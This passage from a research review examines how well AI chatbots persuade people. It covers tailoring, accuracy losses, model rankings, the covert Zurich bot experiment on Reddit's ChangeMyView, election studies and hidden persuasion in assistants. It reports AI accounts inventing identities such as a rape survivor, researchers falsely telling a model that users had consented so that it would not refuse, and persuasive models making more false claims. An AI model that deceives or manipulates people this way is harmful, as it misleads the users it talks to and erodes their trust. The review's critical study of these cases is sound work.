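2. A single message tailored to the person's traits and beliefs.
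3. A six-turn conversation in which the AI argued directly.
4. A six-turn "motivational interview", in which the AI asked questions and let people find their own reasons to change.

The generic message, the tailored message and the direct conversation all moved people by similar amounts, usually 2.5 to 4 points, and the motivational interview was often the weakest. These results did not match either of the two theories under test, that people respond best to arguments made for them and that they change more when they think actively about an argument.

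The two studies may be compatible if a conversation helps by giving the persuader time to present more information. Argyle and colleagues summarized the core argument each participant heard and found the arguments much the same whatever the approach. The motivational interview offered no new information. Their treatments lasted from a few seconds to a few minutes, while the conversations in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues averaged nine minutes, and the models could keep adding facts throughout.

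Tailoring has long attracted bold claims. The consulting firm Cambridge Analytica became famous for the claim that it had used voters' personal data to influence the 2016 Brexit referendum and US presidential election. Experiments since then have had mixed results. *Sensed but Not Told* cites some studies in which messages matched to people's personality or values were more persuasive than generic ones, and others that found little benefit over a good generic instruction. The corrected result from Salvi and colleagues is inconclusive.

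Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of tailoring persuasion to each participant. They gave models the participant's first rating and written explanation, fine-tuned models on conversations that included personal details, and gave the same kind of details to the reward model. The details included age, gender, education, party and how much the person trusted AI. Tailoring increased persuasion by an average of 0.4 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 0.6, and no method added more than one point.

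Argyle and colleagues could not have detected a gain this small, because their experiments could reliably pick up only differences of about 1.5 points or more. Both studies therefore indicate that tailoring adds little, but only the larger one had enough participants to detect the gain.

Tailoring helps only if people differ in which arguments move them. Suppose a campaign for a new railway has one argument about jobs and one about clean air. If young voters respond only to clean air and older voters only to jobs, sending each group its own argument doubles the effect. If both groups find the jobs argument slightly better, personal data doesn't help, and the campaign should send everyone that argument. Small gains from tailoring suggest that, on most policies, most people tend to be moved by the same arguments.

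Tailoring can also backfire. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of donation appeals. Personalized appeals raised more than generic ones in only one of them, and appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. A persuader with poor data about its audience may therefore do better with a generic appeal.

These experiments gave models a short list of facts about a stranger, far less than an assistant learns in a year of conversations. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also points out that most earlier work focused on public policy and used participants from the United States and Britain. People may differ more in what persuades them to take out a loan or stop a medicine than in what persuades them about policy.

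### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used a search-enabled AI model to rate the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81 percent of the claims as more accurate than not. The average hides large differences, because several methods that made models more persuasive also made them less truthful:

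| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of the older one | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Reward model, Llama models | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Supervised fine-tuning, Llama models | +0.3 points (may be chance) | +4.9 points |

The instruction to emphasize facts and evidence also made the most persuasive models less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o received it, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70 to 56 percent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 percent in another.

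The two effects might have a common cause. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary of the study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), suggests that a model asked for more and more facts runs out of reliable ones and starts to offer weaker material. On this account, the falsehoods are a side effect of making more claims and are not what persuades people.

The researchers tested whether making up information makes a model more persuasive by telling the larger Llama model to do so. It was no more persuasive than the same model given the usual instruction to use facts, and may have been slightly less so. But the test was weak, because the instruction to make up information raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A better test would compare a model that invents half its claims with one that invents none. The researchers also found that, among conditions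 with the same total number of claims, those with more false claims were no more persuasive.

If that is right, the loss of accuracy is avoidable in principle. Supervised fine-tuning made models more accurate and no less persuasive. A company that wanted a model to persuade honestly could reward accuracy as well as persuasion, although it would have to check claims on a larger scale than any newsroom attempts. A campaign that cared only about winning would have no reason to reward accuracy.

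To estimate what such a campaign could achieve, the researchers used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive, based on the AI model, instructions, post-training and tailoring. People in those conversations moved 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average, and those who had initially disagreed with the position moved 26.1 points. The AI made 22.5 claims per conversation, 30 percent of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16 percent on average. That is roughly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one.

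### How the newer models rank

All of these models date from May 2025 or earlier. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le tested seven newer ones on 19,145 Americans in August and November 2025. The chatbots argued about a $15 minimum wage and about lower college fees for illegal immigrants. The results below are percentage-point increases in the share of people who took the chatbot's side. They are not comparable with the average shifts on a 100-point scale in the other studies, because a person who moves from "neutral" to "somewhat agree" counts in full toward the increase.

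| Model (August, then November) | Immigration, August | Minimum wage, August | Both issues, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, then Sonnet 4.5 | 22.4 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, then Gemini 3 | 20.9 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| GPT-4.1, then GPT-5 | 19.0 | 11.7 | 15.6 |
| Grok 4 both times | 18.8 | 12.7 | 11.8 |
| Campaign video | 13.5 | 5.9 | not tested |

Anthropic's Claude models ranked first each time, OpenAI's and Google's were usually in the middle, and xAI's Grok was last or close to it. Every chatbot in the August experiment beat the campaign video. Chen, Kalla and Le contrast this with their earlier research, in which an older Claude model did about as well as an advertisement. The evidence that chatbots beat advertisements is weaker than the sample size suggests, because only the immigration half of the August experiment included a video, and the minimum wage figure comes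 from the earlier study, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants.

The ranking also depends on the instructions. In half of the conversations, the models were told to supply facts, the instruction that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues. In the other half, they were told only to persuade. In November GPT-5 moved 20.4 percent of people with the plain instruction, more than any other model, but 11.0 percent with the instruction to supply facts, fewer than any other. Claude and Grok were more persuasive when told to supply facts, and Gemini 3 was slightly less so. Averaged over all the models, the instruction to supply facts made no difference.

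Chen, Kalla and Le's findings seriously challenge the idea that the number of facts drives persuasion. They had an AI model rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies, and heavy use of sources and numbers was unrelated to how much people changed their views. Calls to action, such as suggesting that someone sign a petition, had the strongest relation, and GPT-5 used them most under the plain instruction. But a chatbot is more likely to suggest a petition to someone who already sounds convinced, so the calls may be a result of persuasion as much as a cause. The study also covers only two issues, both long debated in the US. Facts might matter more on the hundreds of less familiar questions in the British study.

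Newer models may also need less prompting to use facts. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), researchers gave a newer model the persuasion instruction from the 2025 study and tested it on some of the same issues. The model made 2.0 claims per message, nearly three times the 2025 study's average of 0.7. Claims per conversation rose by less, to about 8.5, and the comparison is loose because the conversations took place in different experiments.

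### Will it keep growing?

This evidence could mean that models' persuasiveness will level off. Larger models bring small gains, tailoring brings smaller ones, and people stop reading or caring if a model makes too many claims. Hackenburg and colleagues list three possible constraints: the cost of computation, psychological limits on how far people can be persuaded, and the problem of attention that Felix Simon raised. They suggest the third may be the most important.

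Their 2026 contest with human experts offers weak evidence of the flattening. The slowed AI made about 25 fewer claims than the normal one and was 4.2 points less persuasive, a loss of 0.17 points per claim. At the 2025 study's rate of 0.3 points per claim, the loss would have been about 7.5 points. The evidence is weak because the two studies used different issues and models, and slowing a chatbot changes more than its number of claims.

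On another reading, the number of people who can use a strong model matters more than the average strength of the best ones. In the 2025 study, the reward model made the small Llama model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A model of that size runs on a laptop, outside any company's control. Hackenburg and colleagues worry that extremists and hostile governments could build such models.

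Doing this is harder than it sounds. The judge that improved the small model was a version of GPT-4o, trained through OpenAI's service on 56,283 conversations with real people. At the study's average of nine minutes each, those conversations took about 8,400 hours of participants' time. The researchers have not released them. A government could afford to collect its own, but a small extremist group probably could not. The cost will fall as open models improve, because an open model could then serve as the judge.

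Both readings could be true, since persuasion could level off at 15 or 20 points in a long conversation while the number of people who can produce that effect grows from a few companies to thousands of groups. There is also much better evidence for a ceiling on the gains from model size than on the gains from post-training. Researchers outside the AI companies have published only a few attempts to train models for persuasion, and the largest unexplained jump in persuasiveness, between the two versions of GPT-4o, came from a company's routine update.

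Researchers could randomly assign chatbots to make 5, 10, 20 or 40 claims in messages of the same length, at the same speed, to test directly where extra claims stop making the messages more persuasive. They could also repeat the 2025 design every year with the same issues and control group, and apply the same reward-model method to the newest small open model each time. If the leading models stopped improving while the small ones caught up, the danger would come from the number of persuaders, and a threshold on any single model would do little to reduce it. If the leading models pulled further ahead, testing them before release would make more sense.

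Neither experiment would show how long people choose to talk when nobody pays them. Researchers could learn that only by offering the chatbot to ordinary voters and recording how many accept and when they leave.

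## The unauthorized experiment on Reddit's ChangeMyView forum

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people they had not recruited or paid. They posted AI-written comments on ChangeMyView, a debate forum on Reddit, from accounts that looked like ordinary users, and told nobody until they had finished. After the forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, the researchers decided not to publish a peer-reviewed paper, so their results exist only in a short draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

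### The forum and its deltas

On ChangeMyView, people post an opinion they hold and ask others to argue against it. One example, from the content moderation study *Venire* (2024), is that Taylor Swift is an average musician. Posters must be open to changing their minds, and every direct reply must challenge or question some part of the post. The forum had 3.8 million users when Ho (2025) reported on the experiment for the Washington Post.

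Posters award a "delta" to replies that change their view. The name comes from the Greek letter (Δ) that stands for change in mathematics, and users collect deltas like points.

Researchers value deltas because the persuaded person awards them publicly, without pay, in a debate that person chose to start. They have studied the forum for about a decade. *I understand your perspective* (2026) uses a collection of more than 1.2 million comments from before 2016, when no language model could have written them.

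But a delta contains much less information than the ratings in a standard experiment. Users award one delta whether they abandon a lifelong belief or concede a minor point. In a sample discussion in the Zurich draft, the poster argues that schools should pay teachers more in subjects with a shortage. A reply warns that unequal pay would breed resentment, and the poster awards a delta for factors they had "previously ignored", but they may still want unequal pay. Nobody checks a month later whether the new view has lasted.

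### How the experiment worked

The researchers ran most of the experiment automatically:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet screened new posts and dropped any that required knowledge of events after December 2023, which some of the models would not have had.
2. A computer assigned each remaining post at random to receive a generic, personalized or "community-aligned" reply.
3. For a personalized reply, a model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
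4. Language models wrote 16 candidate replies.
5. Another model judged the candidates in a knockout tournament until one remained.
6. One of the accounts posted the winner after a random delay of between 10 minutes and three hours.

For generic replies, the models received only the post. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 wrote both the generic and the personalized replies. For the community-aligned replies, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on comments that had earned deltas so that it would match the forum's style. Choosing among 16 drafts resembles the reward-model method that Hackenburg and colleagues used in 2025.

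In their instructions for guessing people's traits, the researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent and that it need not worry about ethics or privacy. They may have added this to stop the model from refusing. 404 Media published the instructions in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

Many of the replies also included an invented life story. The CMV Mod Team's announcement, *META* (2025), lists accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Another account, arguing against a ban on paid surrogacy, claimed to have worked as a surrogate mother, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. A researcher read every comment before it was posted, but only to screen out harmful content,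 and evidently did not consider false testimony harmful.

### The results in the draft

The researchers commented on 1,061 posts during the four months they evaluated. They left out posts that later disappeared from the forum, which reduced the total to 478. They compared the share of each kind of reply that earned a delta with the share for human commenters. They also compared it with the shares for individual regular users, who had written at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment, and for "experts", regular users who had earned at least 30 deltas before that year began.

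| Author of the reply | Replies that earned a delta | 95% interval | Regular users it beat | Experts it beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized AI | 18.0% | 13 to 25% | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| Generic AI | 16.8% | 12 to 23% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Community-aligned AI | 9.0% | 5 to 14% | 88.9% | 75.4% |
| Human commenters | 2.7% | 2 to 3% | | |

These percentages and their intervals fit three groups of about 160 posts each, which would mean about 70 deltas in all. The personalized AI would then have earned only about two more deltas than the generic one, a difference that chance could easily produce. So although guessing posters' traits caused much of the later anger, the draft contains no good evidence that it made the AI more persuasive. This agrees with the larger controlled experiments, in which tailoring added very little.

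The community-aligned model did about half as well as the other two. It was trained to imitate successful human comments, and perhaps it also has their limits. But it was also the only condition that used a single model, so the cause is unclear.

### Did the AI beat human commenters?

The researchers concluded that AI can surpass "all previously known benchmarks of human persuasiveness". Their design cannot support that conclusion, because they randomly assigned posts to different kinds of AI reply but not to AI or human replies. People on the forum choose which posts to answer and how much effort to make, and many probably type only a quick objection, whereas the AI wrote a full reply every time. Beating the average commenter by a factor of six is therefore much easier than beating the paid, highly motivated debaters whom Hackenburg and colleagues recruited.

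Some of the researchers' choices made the comparison fairer. They counted only people's direct replies to a post, which have to argue against it, and credited each person with any delta awarded in the discussion that followed. They also adjusted for how soon each reply appeared, since early replies may get more attention. Comparing the AI with experts is a harder test than comparing it with the average user, because it leaves out casual users.

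A bigger problem is that the researchers discarded 583 of their 1,061 posts, or 55 percent, and did not explain in the draft whether they had treated the human comments in the same way. If none of the discarded posts produced a delta, the AI's overall rate would fall from about 15 percent to 6.6 percent (70 / 1,061), still more than twice the human rate. This lower rate would be the fairer one to compare if the researchers had left deleted posts in the human figures. The Decoder's totals for the whole experiment, 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, give a rate of 7.7 percent, also below all three rates in the draft.

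Other commenters may also have used AI, as The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) points out. If AI writes more persuasive replies, their comments would have raised the human success rate and made the experiment's AI look less persuasive than it was. There were probably few such commenters. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) reports that detection software flagged less than 1 percent of a sample of 3,000 longer Reddit comments on contentious subjects, though it may have missed some. Bots among the posters would be a bigger problem, because a delta from a bot would not show that a person had changed their mind. Forum members raised this possibility, and the experimenters had no obvious way to rule it out.

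People who post on ChangeMyView are also unusually persuadable. They have announced that they may be wrong, and some probably already had doubts. This affects human and AI commenters alike, so it doesn't explain the gap between them, but it makes 18 percent a poor guide to how often an AI would change minds elsewhere.

Christian Tarsney, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Atlantic that the general finding agreed with laboratory studies, in which AI was more persuasive than most people. The Reddit result is reasonable supporting evidence, but the laboratory contests of 2026 are far better evidence on whether AI out-persuades people. The Reddit experiment mainly adds that the advantage probably doesn't disappear when nobody is paid to take part.

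### What the AI wrote

The AI could invent whatever personal experience best supported its argument, which most human commenters presumably did not do. Its lead over them therefore reflects lying as well as arguing, and comparing the three kinds of reply does not separate the two effects.

*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) made the amount of lying clearer in June 2026. It analyzed 1,532 of the AI's comments, from 33 accounts, using an archive that Reddit had allowed the moderators to release. The typical comment was 226 words long. A language model, Llama 3.3, labeled each comment for claims about identity, ways of agreeing or disagreeing with the poster, appeals to authority, and cues that encourage mental shortcuts. Two people checked a sample of 400 of the shortcut labels and agreed with the model about 95 percent of the time. The model's real accuracy is probably lower,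 because the researchers had used the same sample to improve the instructions they gave it.

| What the comment contained | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagreement with or correction of the poster | 93% |
| Reference to an outside source, such as a law or a study | 75% |
| Agreement with or concession to the poster | 73% |
| Authority drawn from personal experience | 65% |
| Mention of someone's identity, such as age, race or politics | 46% |
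| First-person claim to an identity, such as a job or a trauma | 43% |

If the labels are right, more than four in ten comments contained a false statement about who was speaking, since an AI has no job, race or childhood. The rape survivor and the trauma counselor were therefore extreme examples of a routine tactic. The press linked the invented identities to personalization, but nobody outside the team can check this because the archive doesn't show which kind of reply each comment was.

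Jaidka and Ahmed classify 46 percent of the comments as identity targeting, but one of their examples counts because it mentions teenagers as a group in an argument about mental health. A model that knew nothing about the poster could write a comment like that, so the figure does not show that nearly half the comments exploited a guess about the person they answered.

Jaidka and Ahmed also found cues for mental shortcuts in most comments. The most common, in 44 percent, was the availability heuristic, which leads people to judge how frequent something is by how easily an example comes to mind. For example, one account defended ordinary voters by describing construction workers it claimed to have met who understood social issues better than political analysts. The researchers also single out confirmation bias in their summary, but it appeared in only 24 percent of comments, fifth among the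 eight cues they looked for.

Jaidka and Ahmed compared these patterns with earlier studies of human comments on the forum, in which most commenters made no appeal to authority and those who did usually drew on their own experience. The AI appealed to authority in nearly every comment and usually cited an outside source. This suggests that the AI argued differently from people, but a comparison with human replies to the same posts would be more convincing, and they say it remains to be done. They did not measure whether any of these tactics earned deltas. The AI's frequent citations fit the laboratory evidence that supplying information persuades people, but a human commenter who spent half an hour on every reply might cite as many sources.

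### Disclosure and withdrawal

The researchers wrote to the moderators on March 17, 2025, and asked to tell the forum's members about the experiment. They admitted breaking the rule against undisclosed AI comments and apologized. One moderator told The Atlantic that the researchers seemed surprised by how badly the moderators reacted. The moderators asked them not to publish, but they refused, and the moderators complained to the university.

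The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning but said that it could not legally prevent publication, that the risks were minimal, and that suppressing the study would be out of proportion to the value of its findings. The moderators told the forum's members about the experiment on April 26 and listed 13 accounts that were still active so that members could read the comments in context.

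The commission had approved arguments based on people's values, but the researchers switched to personalized arguments without consulting it again, and the moderators complained about this too. The researchers relied on a provision that let them apply for approval of a group of studies before settling the details of each one.

The university then revealed that its commission had been uneasy about the project from the beginning. The commission had called it "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules in full. This advice was not binding because the university made researchers responsible for their own projects, so the researchers could ignore it and still describe the study as approved.

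Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the company banned the remaining accounts and prepared legal demands. Within days the university announced that the researchers, whom it never named, had decided of their own accord not to publish. The researchers also closed public access to the draft, but Retraction Watch, which covered the dispute in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), had kept a copy. One of the researchers wrote to a Zurich colleague, Giovanni Spitale, that the team was receiving "dozens of death threats".

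### The ethical argument

The researchers' best argument was that the experiment required secrecy. Propagandists don't disclose that their accounts are bots, so an experiment with labeled bots would not have measured the danger the researchers were worried about. They thought the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. They also said that posters on ChangeMyView ask for counterarguments and that none of the comments supported harmful positions.

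The claim that the accounts avoided harmful positions is hard to believe, because The Decoder found one arguing that people born with severe disabilities should be killed. It is true that users had asked for counterarguments, but they had asked other people, on a forum that banned undisclosed AI.

Many researchers who study online communities condemned the experiment. Amy Bruckman of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it the worst violation of internet research ethics she had ever seen. Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder compared it with a 2012 experiment in which Facebook secretly altered what users saw for a week to study their emotions. She thought the Reddit experiment was worse because it felt much more personal. Spitale, who had found that AI could write more persuasive disinformation than people could, opposed experimenting on Reddit users without their knowledge.

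The critics and the university were partly concerned with different harms. The university considered whether reading a comment was likely to traumatize anyone, and probably few people were traumatized. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried about the forum itself, which works only if members believe they are talking to people. Losing that trust harms everyone who uses the forum, including those who never saw an AI comment.

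Secrecy was also less necessary than the researchers claimed. Participants couldn't be told which comments came from an AI, but they could have known that a study was taking place. Volunteers from the forum could have agreed weeks in advance that some replies to their posts over the next few months might come from a machine, and they would probably have forgotten about it most of the time. The moderators say they would have refused permission for the actual study, but they often help researchers who ask first. They also pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on anyone.

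*Public Discourse Sandbox* (2025) proposes a separate platform for people who have consented. This would be more ethical, but its users would again be volunteers who knew researchers were watching them, which would restore some of the artificiality the Zurich team wanted to avoid.

The study did not need an AI posing as a rape survivor. Without the invented identities, the experiment would have been less cruel and more informative, because a delta would have been evidence that the argument had worked.

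The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a network that defends researchers' access to technology companies' data, warned in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) that companies use scandals like this one as an excuse to shut out independent researchers. It also thought companies were probably running many more unethical experiments of this kind with even less oversight. It gave no evidence for this, and such evidence would be hard to get without the disclosure rules it wants.

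### Covert persuasion in practice

People who regard persuasion as a catastrophic danger can point to how easy the experiment was. A small academic team using publicly available models ran 34 fake accounts for four months and earned more than a hundred deltas. The researchers reported that no user voiced suspicion that an AI had written the comments. A government could run thousands of such accounts and would not need to read each comment before posting it.

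By the time the moderators made their announcement, Reddit had removed about 20 of the 34 accounts for breaking its terms of service. The company has not explained how it identified them, and Lee said it had not known about the experiment, so it may have caught them for behaving like spam. Spammers can open new accounts when they lose old ones, and the researchers finished their study despite the removals. Reddit later improved its detection tools, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

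The experiment is much weaker evidence that covert AI could shift opinion across a society. Felix Simon objected that winning people's attention is harder than persuading them, and ChangeMyView removes that difficulty. Its posters want to hear the other side, explain their reasons in advance and read the replies. People also lose little by changing their minds on many of the subjects. Committed supporters of a political party might have insulted or ignored the same accounts on their own forum.

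Those who see persuasion as an ordinary harm can also cite the response: the university issued a warning, Reddit banned the accounts, and the researchers gave up publishing, without anyone having measured how dangerous the models were. But almost all of this happened because the researchers disclosed the experiment. Had they been working for a campaign or a foreign government, they would not have written to the moderators in March, and the 13 surviving accounts could have gone on posting.

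## Whether the effect lasts and holds outside paid experiments

The people who debated the Zurich team's accounts on Reddit had come to the forum to hear opposing views. Voters in an election are harder to persuade, because most already prefer one candidate and have heard months of argument about both.

### Candidates and votes

Lin and colleagues ran chatbot experiments before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, and published them in *Nature* in December 2025. The American experiment had 2,306 participants, who rated their support for the candidates from 0 to 100, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. They also explained their preferences in writing, and the researchers gave these explanations to the chatbot, Smithsonian magazine reported. A computer then assigned each person a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris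 or Donald Trump. The conversations lasted about six minutes, and people knew they were talking to an AI.

When the conversation was about policy, the pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump supporters 3.9 points toward her, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters 2.3 points toward him. People whose chatbot agreed with them became firmer in their choice. In Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved by up to 10 points, according to *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), an AFP report in Vanguard. Americans may have moved less because they had already heard so much about both candidates.

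AEI, a think tank in Washington, puts the shift among Trump supporters at about four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. But a six-minute conversation takes six to twelve times as long as a 30- to 60-second advertisement. The chatbot may therefore be no more persuasive per minute, which matters to campaigns that struggle to get voters' time.

The researchers also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. According to David Rand, a senior author of the study, about one in ten people in Canada and Poland changed their answer, as did about one in 25 in the United States. He told AFP that voting intentions are not the same as votes. Someone who changes their answer a few minutes after a conversation may still hear from the other side many times before election day.

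AI conversations can change some political behavior as well as stated opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which AI conversations had sizable effects on real actions such as signing petitions. People can sign a petition in a few seconds, while they are still at the screen and the arguments are fresh, but they usually vote later, so an effect on voting would have to last until then.

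### How much remains

Most of the effect on political opinions disappears within weeks or months. In the American election experiment, about a third remained after a month, which would leave about 1.3 of the 3.9 points among Trump supporters. Rand said about half remained in the British study of policy issues, but Hackenburg and colleagues report 36 percent for one group that talked with GPT-4o and 42 percent for another. In the later contest with human experts, about 14 percent of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months.

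Chen, Kalla and colleagues measured how quickly the effects of a chatbot and of a human speaker fade. In the first experiment of *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, some people talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about college fees for illegal immigrants. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher who supported lower fees. The table gives the effects on a five-point scale, compared with people who watched an unrelated video:

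| | Right afterwards | Five weeks later | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.363 | 0.206 | 57% |
| Video of a teacher | 0.349 | 0.196 | 56% |

The effects of persuasion by AI and by people were almost identical at the start and faded at the same rate. Support for lower fees rose by about 13 percentage points in both groups and was still about 5 points higher five weeks later, a steeper drop than on the scale. Persuasion by AI therefore seems to fade about as fast as persuasion by people, and Rand noted that social scientists rarely find any effect after a month.

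Fading effects matter less to an election campaign than to someone who wants to change a society. A campaign can talk to voters in the last week, so that little of the effect fades before they vote. A government that wanted its citizens to hold a new belief for years would have to keep persuading them, unless the belief became part of how they saw themselves or their friends came to share it.

### Conspiracy beliefs

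An early experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found a much more durable change. GPT-4 talked with people about a conspiracy theory they believed and argued against it. Their belief fell by 20 percent, and the drop was still there two months later. Linch considers this far better than earlier attempts to reduce such beliefs, although the study did not compare the AI with human persuaders.

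The drop may have lasted because a conspiracy theory rests on specific claims. Someone who learns that a suspicious photograph has an ordinary explanation loses a reason to believe the theory, and little in daily life will restore it. But the news, friends and political parties influence opinions about taxes or immigration every day, so a changed opinion on those subjects tends to revert.

The 2026 follow-up by Costello and colleagues supports the original result, at least right after the conversation. Belief fell by an average of 9.1 points even among people the researchers had warned about the AI's aim.

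Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The AI argued either for or against the theory. On average, the models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and people who heard the case for the theory trusted AI more afterwards than those who heard the case against it.

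Other findings in the study are more reassuring. Later corrections reversed the increase in belief, which is evidence that misled people can still change their minds. Telling the model to use only accurate information also made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and one recent model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote them. But the researchers made sure that the people they had misled received a correction. Someone a chatbot misleads outside the study may never receive one, or may get it from a source they don't trust.

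### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

In all these experiments, people sat down for a conversation whose purpose was to persuade them. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when persuasion is hidden inside an assistant that people use for other things. A computer assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups:

1. The first group used a chatbot, built for the experiment, that covertly argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally.
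2. The second group used an ordinary chatbot.
3. The third group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation that openly tried to persuade them.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot moved people's attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around the average, were 25 points on a 100-point scale, the effects would be less than 1 point and 9 points. On a policy question with two possible answers, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points.

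The covert effect is small enough to be due to chance. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison between them would have a margin of error of about ±0.085 standard deviations. The true effect could then be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.12. Adjusting for people's earlier views would narrow this range, but even 0.12 is only a third of the effect of the open conversation.

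The open conversation changed some participants' minds about this policy in the same experiment, so the covert chatbot's failure can't be explained by fixed views or a survey too crude to detect changes. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

The comparison may favor the open conversation, because people had less time to forget it if it came shortly before the final survey. But if its effect shrank to a third of its original size, as in the American election experiment, it would still be 0.12, more than three times the covert effect.

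The small covert effect has two possible explanations. Hidden arguments may be weak, perhaps because a chatbot that must stay inconspicuous can't present much evidence. Or the subject may seldom have come up, since most people ask an assistant about recipes, emails and homework, and may go weeks without mentioning economic policy. If one user in ten raised the subject, and each of them moved as far as the people in the open conversation, the average over the whole group would be 0.036 standard deviations, almost exactly what Kalla found. If the second explanation is right, covert persuasion would work much better on subjects that people ask about constantly, such as their health, their money or a war in the news.

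The experiment also covered only one policy, and the chatbot always argued against a view the person already held, which is probably the hardest kind of persuasion. A company or a misaligned system could raise the subject itself instead of waiting for it to come up, or slant its answers to related questions, although users would then be more likely to notice. Eight weeks is also short compared with the years many people will spend with the same assistant.

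A 2026 study in *Science Advances* found more influence than Kalla's study did. Hidden bias in an AI writing assistant's suggestions shifted the views of the people who used it. Both results could hold if influence depends on the amount of exposure. Someone who writes about an issue with a biased assistant encounters the bias while thinking about that issue, whereas Kalla's participants encountered it only if they brought the subject up. People who accept a suggestion also make it part of their own text, which may make them slower to doubt it. Students and office workers who draft documents with an assistant could therefore be more exposed than people who chat with one.

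### The price of a conversation

A campaign or foreign government that doesn't run a popular assistant has to pay to reach people. Chen and colleagues estimated this cost by trying to recruit people in three ways. They counted how many people talked to the chatbot and assumed that each conversation raised support by 5 percentage points, the effect that remained after five weeks. At that rate, a campaign would need 20 conversations to gain one supporter.

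| How they found people | Cost per conversation | Cost per supporter gained |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 payment for talking | $2.64 | $53 |
| Paid volunteers on Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

Generating the chatbot's side of the conversation cost about 5 cents, so nearly all the money went on finding people and paying them.

Their figure of $100 for ordinary campaign advertising uses a much more pessimistic assumption. People watching a video attentively in an experiment differ from people waiting for it to end on YouTube, so the researchers asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the experimental effect would remain. The median answer was 14 percent, and the lowest was 1 percent. The researchers used the lowest, which reduced the 5-point effect to 0.05 points. Each viewing cost 5 cents, so gaining one supporter cost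 $0.05 / 0.0005, or $100.

The researchers did not reduce the chatbot's effect. With the median answer of 14 percent, the advertisement's effect would be 0.7 points and a supporter would cost about $7, a small fraction of the cost with the chatbot. If the same 14 percent applied to the chatbot, its cost per supporter would rise to between about $340 and $530. The researchers acknowledge both assumptions, and they noticed that people who came through Meta were less willing to engage with the chatbot than paid volunteers were. The estimate therefore does not show that chatbots are cheaper than advertising. It also dates from early 2025, and *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* found that newer models were more persuasive than a campaign video. But a model twice as persuasive would only halve the cost per supporter, to between $24 and $37.

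The number of people willing to talk to the chatbot limits a campaign more than the price does. Prolific has about 110,000 active American users, so talking to every one of them would gain about 5,500 supporters. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the advertisement that offered a dollar, and 73 of them wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If half of all American adults saw it, the researchers estimate that a campaign would get about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 supporters. That is about as many supporters per person reached as the YouTube advertisement gained, even under assumptions that favor the chatbot.

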